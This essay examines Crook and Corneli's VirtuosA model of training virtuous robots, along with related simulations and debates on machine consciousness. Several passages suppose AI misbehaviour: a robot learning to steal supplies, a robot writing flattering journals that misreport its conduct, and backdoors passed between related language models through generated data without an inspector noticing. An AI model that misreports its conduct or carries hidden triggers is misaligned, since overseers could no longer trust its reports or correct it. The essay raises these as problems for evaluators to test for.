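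The same results suggest an easier way to reduce aggression than training robots to be virtuous. Players were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or when rivals returned soon after being hit, so a site manager might prevent most of the thefts by ordering more supplies and repairing robots quickly. That would not help with the kind of robot Crook has in mind, which leaves the site for places that nobody has arranged to suit it.

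Learning from a mentor works in some settings. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to visit a set of spheres in the right order, which an expert already knew. The agents learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route after it had left, and finally to do the task without its help. Agents scored nothing if they had no memory, no expert, or no extra training signal that made them track the expert's position. Agents learned more if the expert came and went during training. VirtuosA has counterparts to all of this, since M comes and goes and social attachment makes R1 attend to it.

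But Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents earned points by copying the expert. Their results are good evidence for the first phase, in which M teaches R1 to make deliveries, but much weaker evidence for the third, in which M demonstrates something that takes R1 time and earns it nothing. Learners also don't always benefit from an expert, even when they might. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents that could see an expert did no better than agents that could not, and an added training signal meant to encourage social learning made no clear difference.

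Greater intelligence does not seem to remove the need for something like M. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) placed eight recent language models in grid worlds with hidden rules. In one world, apples grew back faster if the players left other apples nearby, and every team eventually depleted the orchard. The strongest model reasoned explicitly about the dilemma in its notes, yet still depleted the shared supply or was exploited. This fits Crook's view that good conduct takes more than good reasoning. The results are less encouraging about the power of example. In groups of different models, one cooperative agent could keep a shared river clean, though this lowered its own score, but it could not save the orchard.

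### Forgiveness, rules and consequences

Crook and Corneli also use VirtuosA to redescribe other people's programs. Their simplest case is generous tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players decide whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses an amount c and gives the other a larger benefit b. A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and after every round in which the other player cooperated. If the other player defected, the player using the strategy forgives, meaning that they cooperate anyway, with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when c is 1 and b is 3.

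In VirtuosA's terms, the executive centre holds the value of cooperating first, the thought centre holds the rules for later rounds, and the reward centre depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. Working memory has to store only the other player's last move. Crook and Corneli suggest that this might be a minimal example of the virtue of forgiveness. They add that against a partner who always defects, the player will tend to defect and cooperate only now and then, but this is true only if the cost is more than half the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the player would cooperate with such a partner in two rounds out of three.

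The formula gives the highest safe rate of forgiveness. A permanent defector who receives 3 in two rounds out of three averages 2 a round, the same as two loyal cooperators each earn after subtracting their costs. If the strategy forgave more often, defectors would earn more than cooperators. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) used the same cost and benefit in several simulations but forgave only one time in three. They found that some forgiveness stops defection from spreading through a group, while too much rewards the defector. A forgiving person would also want to know why the other player defected, but the formula does not take reasons into account.

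Crook and Corneli also redescribe a more elaborate program, Push Singh's EM-ONE, in which two simulated characters cooperate to assemble a table. Singh wrote the characters' wish to help into the program, so they did not have to acquire it. Both programs fit VirtuosA, but this is weak evidence for the model, because a program that always defected would fit just as easily, with defection as the value in its executive centre.

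The same flexibility lets a designer configure VirtuosA for other ethical theories. Rules would go into the thought centre and social attachment, estimates of consequences would go into the emotion and reward centres, and the executive centre would do most of the weighing of an act in its context. So the structure alone does not make a robot virtuous. A designer who gave the reward centre a very high weight, before any mentor was involved, would probably get a robot much like R1 in its thieving phase.

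### Habits that do not carry over, and habits that stick

Crook and Corneli acknowledge that they are assuming R1's new habits will generalise to variations on the scenario, so that it can be kind in other contexts. R1 has practised repairing a disabled robot and giving it supplies. It may have learned to help others, or only to repeat this routine, in which case it might bring bricks to a robot that had stopped to recharge. A researcher could test this by removing M and changing the site. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes a comparable set-up, in which simulated learners forage alongside an expert in a small grid world and then continue without it.

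A more worrying problem is that the weights grow over long periods in proportion to how often a part's ideas lead to action. Each theft therefore strengthens the habit of stealing and may also strengthen the habit centre as a whole, leaving the executive centre with relatively less influence just when R1 needs it. The process that is supposed to make kindness automatic can make vice automatic in the same way. Willard makes the same point about people in the Renovaré text: "Terrorists as well as saints are the outcome of spiritual formation."

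The timing in the example makes this worse, because M leaves before R2 arrives and returns only after theft has become a habit. A more careful trainer could keep M on site while R1 explores, or limit how much weight the habit centre can gain. Neither change would be difficult, but limiting the habit centre's weight would also slow the growth of good habits.

### The robot's values and its mentor

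According to Crook and Corneli's implementation plan, the executive centre acts on "externally determined values". For Willard, by contrast, the will is the source of a person's originality and freedom. Crook seems to accept this difference, since according to Entrepreneurial Leaders, he denies in his book that machines can have libertarian free will, roughly the power to make choices that prior causes do not determine. This still leaves open who chooses the values and how R1 gets them. In the example, R1 learns kindness because its executive centre already places a high value on what M does.

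R1 values M because M has brought it rewards, not because M is good. For the same reason, R1 would also become attached to a mentor that stole, perhaps faster, since that mentor's lessons would be worth 6.6 instead of 2.8 in the invented example. Having a person steer M helps only if that person is kind and skilled enough to show kindness through a robot.

Even a mentor that behaves well might pass on something bad if it and the learner ran on related language models. Researchers have found that when a model instructed to prefer owls generates sequences of numbers, another model built from the same base model can come to prefer owls by training on them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends this finding to learned capabilities and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The finding does not apply directly to R1, which learns by watching what M does. It would apply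 if a company took a short cut and trained the learner on text its mentor had generated. An inspector who watched only the mentor's conduct might then see nothing wrong.

Willard also doubted that people become loving by copying loving acts. In the Renovaré text he warns that those who try to be loving just by acting patiently and kindly will quickly fail, because they lack love itself, a readiness and longing to secure the good of others. VirtuosA's closest equivalent is R1's growing attachment to R2. Crook and Corneli say that M's example increases this attachment, but they don't explain why watching somebody repair a robot should make R1 care about that robot rather than about pleasing M.

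Crook and Corneli admit the model's Western bias and want future work to study the cultural differences it leaves out. These differences would soon matter to anyone who trained a robot this way, because mentors teach their own culture's manners along with its virtues. R1 would learn to repair a colleague's machine without asking, even in a workplace where this may be an insult rather than a kindness.

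## Judging whether a machine is virtuous

Crook and Corneli want the robot to help judge itself. They take the idea from Willard, who asked whether anyone can measure moral and spiritual growth and favoured methods such as keeping a journal and talking with another person. Willard wanted assessment to help people see where they are and where they are going, and he assumed that each of them "owns" his or her formation. Crook and Corneli conclude that a robot should likewise be able to recognise its own virtues, or its lack of them. Nobody can prepare it for every situation, so it will probably have to judge for itself what to learn and how well it has learned.

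They suggest that trainers could first teach the robot to model the values and virtues of others, perhaps through stories, as a step towards understanding its own moral state. A robot that noticed another robot had different values could then practise tolerance. It might even help the other robot live up to those values, provided they did not flatly contradict its own.

All this is more like coaching than examining, as when a teacher reads a pupil's journal to see what to work on next. Crook and Corneli do not propose a pass mark that a care home could use to decide whether a robot is safe to leave alone with residents at night.

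### What an outside examiner could check

R1, the robot that learns to steal on the construction site, shows why a machine's own account would not be enough to judge whether it is virtuous. Crook and Corneli point out that R1 is unaware that its habit is bad, so if it kept a journal at the time, it might truthfully record that deliveries were getting faster and not report anything wrong.

Even a robot that understood theft could report its behaviour wrongly. If its trainers rewarded good journals, reinforcement learning would favour whatever entries scored well, and an honest entry about a day when the robot behaved badly might score poorly. Willard's journal-keeper wants to improve and gains nothing by fooling himself, but a company that uses the journals to sell its robots could gain from entries that make them look better than they are.

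An examiner could start by comparing the journal with footage from the site's cameras. It would also help to inspect the robot's internal activity. Crook and Corneli mention Alan Turing's view that a machine's teacher should be ignorant of its internal structure, but they note that researchers now often study internal activity. They allow mentors varying degrees of access to it. VirtuosA would suit this kind of inspection because goals and actions compete in its working memory, and a log could include those that were not selected.

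In an invented example, two robots each help R2 a hundred times out of a hundred. In the first robot, the idea of robbing R2 never rises above an activation of 0.05. In the second, it reaches 0.75 every time, just below the 0.80 for helping. They behave identically, but a small distraction could make the second robot go back to robbing R2. Aristotle would have called that robot self-controlled rather than virtuous. If character filters out bad options before anyone considers them, as Crook and Corneli say, only the first robot has much character.

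Tests of conduct need many trials. If R1 has 300 chances to steal and takes none, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it steals less than 1% of the time. A robot that stole 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a theft (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a site with 50 such chances a day, a 1% rate would still mean a theft every other day on average. The estimate holds only for situations like the ones in the test, and only if R1 behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

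### Virtuous agents on five islands

Researchers have built other virtue-based systems and measured how they behave. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a simulation called BridgeWorld, in which a hundred agents live on a central island with no food. Every day each agent crosses a bridge to one of four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. Each crossing carries a 10% risk of falling into the water. Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for help or beg.

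An agent's response depends on its honesty, courage and generosity, each a number from −1 to +1. The courage scale runs from cowardice at −1 to recklessness at +1, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. The strength of the current is a random number on the same scale, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds that number. If the rescue fails, both agents drown.

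Stenseke's rules for rescue make the golden mean the best level of courage, at least when only immediate drownings count and there is a single possible rescuer. That level is 0, exactly halfway between the vices. If every value on the scale is equally likely, a rescue in a current of 0 succeeds half the time. Both agents drown if it fails and neither drowns if it succeeds, so an attempt loses one life on average, the same as leaving the agent in the water to drown. Attempts save lives on average in weaker currents and lose lives in stronger ones.

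Agents learn by adjusting these numbers according to a reward that stands in for eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for flourishing. Stenseke compared agents rewarded for self-interest, agents rewarded by praise and blame from others, and agents with a hybrid of selfish and selfless rewards. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, meaning another agent that had the same type of reward and had earned more of it. New agents replaced those that died. The table gives average deaths per day after 1,000 days, over ten runs of each version. (Stenseke divides his figures by five to fit his graphs, and the table multiplies them back.)

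| Source of reward | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | – |
| Self-interest | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless hybrid | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The result for praise casts some doubt on Rolf and Crook's earlier proposal for robots that learn from social approval. Agents that learned from praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, and the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs of the non-learners. Stenseke attributes this partly to praise encouraging reckless rescues and gifts of food that the giver needed.

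The results with exemplars are relevant to VirtuosA's mentor. Copying a successful agent helped the hybrid group very slightly, but the selfish group lost five more lives a day, because its most successful agent was the one that had refused the most requests. Copying seems to have strengthened whatever behaviour the reward already favoured. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also prefer to study behaviour that emerges from learning, because they think imposing any one type of morality from above is risky. The BridgeWorld results suggest that designers who avoid imposing rules still shape behaviour a good deal through the reward.

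Stenseke answers the objection that agents trained on outcomes are really consequentialists by arguing that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces the act. This is a fair answer, and an examiner could test it by switching off the learning, changing the pay-offs and checking whether the agent still behaves the same way.

Stenseke acknowledges several limits. Each situation in BridgeWorld calls on only one virtue, so honesty never conflicts with kindness. The number of deaths is a crude measure that ignores justice and respect, and in real life an examiner may have no such count. An agent's courage is easy to read when it is a single number, but he warns that a large neural network may be as impenetrable as a human brain.

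### A care robot with adjustable character

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She says she will take it and then doesn't. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose or alert a care worker. Its character consists of three settings: the weight it gives her autonomy, the weight it gives her wellbeing, and the level of risk it will accept. It also has fixed rules and a store of judgements from an experienced care practitioner, and it may break a rule if those judgements and its character both support doing so.

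All four robot characters tested promptly alerted the care worker about a drug such as insulin, where a missed dose can kill. They differed over a painkiller. When the resident had missed no earlier doses, a cautious robot that valued autonomy kept reminding her, a bolder one eventually recorded the missed dose and left her alone, and one that put wellbeing first called the care worker after she twice failed to keep her word.

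Two ethicists rated each robot in six cases on a scale from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. But Ramanayake and Nallur asked them to take the robot's assigned character into account. One ethicist gave middling marks to two robots that had called for help over a drug of medium importance, reasoning that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have overridden the expert's opinion. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted according to its assigned character, and a robot with a consistently bad character could do quite well by that measure.

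The robot's records are more useful to an examiner than a journal would be. They show which rules a decision broke and which past cases influenced it, so a care home that disagrees with the decision can find the case and correct it.

### Language models with a trained character

Some companies now also train chatbots towards a particular character. In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it wants its model Claude to have. Claude and the two simulated systems are not tests of VirtuosA, and their resemblance to it does not imply that Crook influenced them.

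A constitution gives examiners a standard to apply, but it is not evidence that the model meets it. Journals are even less reliable as evidence for language models, because a model that has learned from descriptions of good character can describe it very well and would probably write an excellent journal however it behaved. The better test is to compare what the model says with what it does. For example, an examiner could ask a model whether it would read a colleague's private messages to finish a job sooner, and then, on another day, give it such a job with access to the messages.

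The situations also have to be new to the model. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that a neural network trained on care workers' behaviour may act inconsistently even in cases it saw during training, and that passing every laboratory test does not guarantee good performance outside the laboratory. Their warning applies equally to chatbots and to Crook and Corneli's assumption that R1's kindness will generalise.

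### Is acting kindly the same as being kind?

A robot could pass all these tests and still face an objection from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people act virtuously only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character. A man who visits his sick aunt because he hopes to inherit her house isn't kind, even though a kind nephew would also visit her. R1 seems similar to this man, since it helps R2 because M's example has made helping rewarding.

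One reply is that children begin in much the same way. A girl may at first share her sweets because her father smiles when she does, and years later share them when nobody is watching. An examiner can look for the same change in R1 by removing M and any reward for helping, and by changing what R2 needs so that a memorised routine would not work. If R1 still helps, even though doing so leaves it worse off, it values helping for its own sake in every way that affects its behaviour.

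The reply works for choice and settled character, but it leaves out feeling. Most of us think a kind person also feels bad when somebody else is hurt. R1's emotion centre attaches a positive or negative value to an idea, but it is far from obvious that R1 feels anything.

### Crook on consciousness and ChatGPT

In his article on whether an AI could be a person, Crook distinguishes two senses of consciousness. Access consciousness is the representation of something, such as an apple, so that a person can think and reason about it, for example by working out that taking the teacher's apple might lead to detention. Phenomenal consciousness is the experience itself, such as how that apple tastes. In Thomas Nagel's example, we could learn everything about a bat's senses and still not know what it is like to be the bat.

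Crook doubts that experience is a property of matter or of how matter behaves. He notes that a dead brain is still a brain but has no consciousness. Ions flow in a battery as well as in a nerve cell, and the gut has more than 500 million neurons without being conscious. Length and weight apply to matter but not to consciousness. People also experience free will, whereas he thinks everything material follows fixed causes.

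These arguments are weaker than he suggests. A stopped clock has all its parts and doesn't tell the time, yet timekeeping needs nothing beyond the parts and their movement. The battery and the gut show that ions and neurons are not sufficient by themselves, but the way a brain organises them may be what matters. A football score has no weight either. The argument from free will assumes that the experience of choosing freely is accurate, which is part of what is in dispute. There is still what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. An account of what the brain does seems to leave out why any of it feels like something. This is an equally good reason for doubt about chips and about brains, so it can't by itself show that one has experience and the other lacks it.

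Crook argues that ChatGPT has no experience of an apple because it has never seen or tasted one. He allows that its internal representations of apples might give it some kind of access consciousness, but remains sceptical because it runs on material things. He also denies that ChatGPT is a person, because persons can be in relationship with one another and ChatGPT does not intend to communicate or try to be friendly. Crook says it is "just spewing out highly probable sequences of words". He adds that, from a theological perspective, personhood presumes spirit, which no algorithm has.

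Newer training methods have made parts of Crook's description of language models out of date. He explains that a model assigns probabilities to possible next words, picks one as if with a weighted die, and repeats the process. Chatbots still produce text in broadly this way, but he calls the process "based entirely on the learned statistics of word sequences". That was already incomplete for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which rewards the model for reaching a correct result. The probabilities now partly reflect which answers were rated well or were correct, as well as what people tend to write. "The moon is made of cheese" may be a common string of words, but a current chatbot will normally say that it is false. No model has tasted an apple, but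 many now learn from images, so "never seen an apple" needs some qualification.

Crook can't rule out that a chatbot has intentions in his sense by saying that the program merely continues a text in the most likely way, because a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either. His verdict therefore rests mostly on his belief about spirit. None of this shows that a chatbot does have such intentions.

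### Anil Seth's different reason for doubt

In September 2023 Crook debated consciousness and free will with Anil Seth, an atheist and neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, on Premier Unbelievable?'s *The Big Conversation* (2023). In his article, Crook presents Seth as one of many neuroscientists who believe the brain gives rise to consciousness and who try to measure it by how far the brain integrates information. Crook sides with Sharon Dirckx, who accepts that brain states and consciousness go together but says science has not shown what the connection is.

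Seth has become one of the best-known sceptics of machine consciousness. In the summary of his 2025 prize essay published by the Berggruen Institute, he argues that the brain is not a computer, that computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that consciousness may be a property of life. He also thinks that our psychological biases lead us to project consciousness onto machines. On Big Think's *Anil Seth*, he illustrates his scepticism by saying that nobody expects a simulated hurricane to produce real wind or rain. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, reports that in his 2026 TED talk he called conscious AI very unlikely and a really bad idea, and said that when we overestimate machines "we underestimate ourselves".

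Crook and Seth thus reach similar conclusions about chatbots for different reasons. Crook thinks no arrangement of matter is likely to be enough, while Seth thinks the right kind of matter may be essential and may have to be alive. They would probably disagree about an artificial organism with its own metabolism, which Seth's view allows for.

Both may be wrong about computers. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel counts Seth among several prominent doubters, but he also says that leading experts commonly see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term, and that they are unlikely to have missed a simple argument against it. An examiner should not treat it as established that a robot has no feelings.

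### Can software have a will but no spirit?

Crook's denial that machines have spirit seems to conflict with VirtuosA, which has a part that stands for the will. Willard uses "will" and "spirit" for the same thing. Crook explains that "will" describes what it does and "spirit" describes what it is, which is something non-physical. Crook and Corneli also quote the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk as saying that intelligent machines "eventually also compel the recognition of spirit", which is hard to reconcile with Crook's later article.

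The article also includes the remark that "algorithms are about function not experience". VirtuosA copies what the will does, which implies nothing about what the will is. Crook and Corneli's shared store, which they call "conscious working memory" in full, makes goals available to the rest of the system for reasoning and action. That is close to access consciousness, if we define it by what it does, and it likewise implies nothing about experience. So Crook can consistently model the functions of will and consciousness without claiming that the machine experiences anything.

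Seth's hurricane example helps show how much the copy would be worth. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, because adding is purely a matter of function. Much of kindness is like adding. If R1 repairs R2, then R2 works again, whatever was going on inside R1. But caring about R2 may be more like the storm, in that simulating it may not produce the real thing.

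The distinction limits what Crook can say about moral agency. If good conduct depends only on function, a robot without a spirit could in principle behave as well as any person, and its lack of human-level agency would not show in its behaviour. If Crook thinks it would show, he needs to say where an examiner could look for it. He also describes the spirit as the ultimate source of a person's freedom, and people usually blame only those who could have chosen otherwise. On his view, then, R1 could be a thief by habit without deserving blame, and R2's owner should complain to the people who trained R1.
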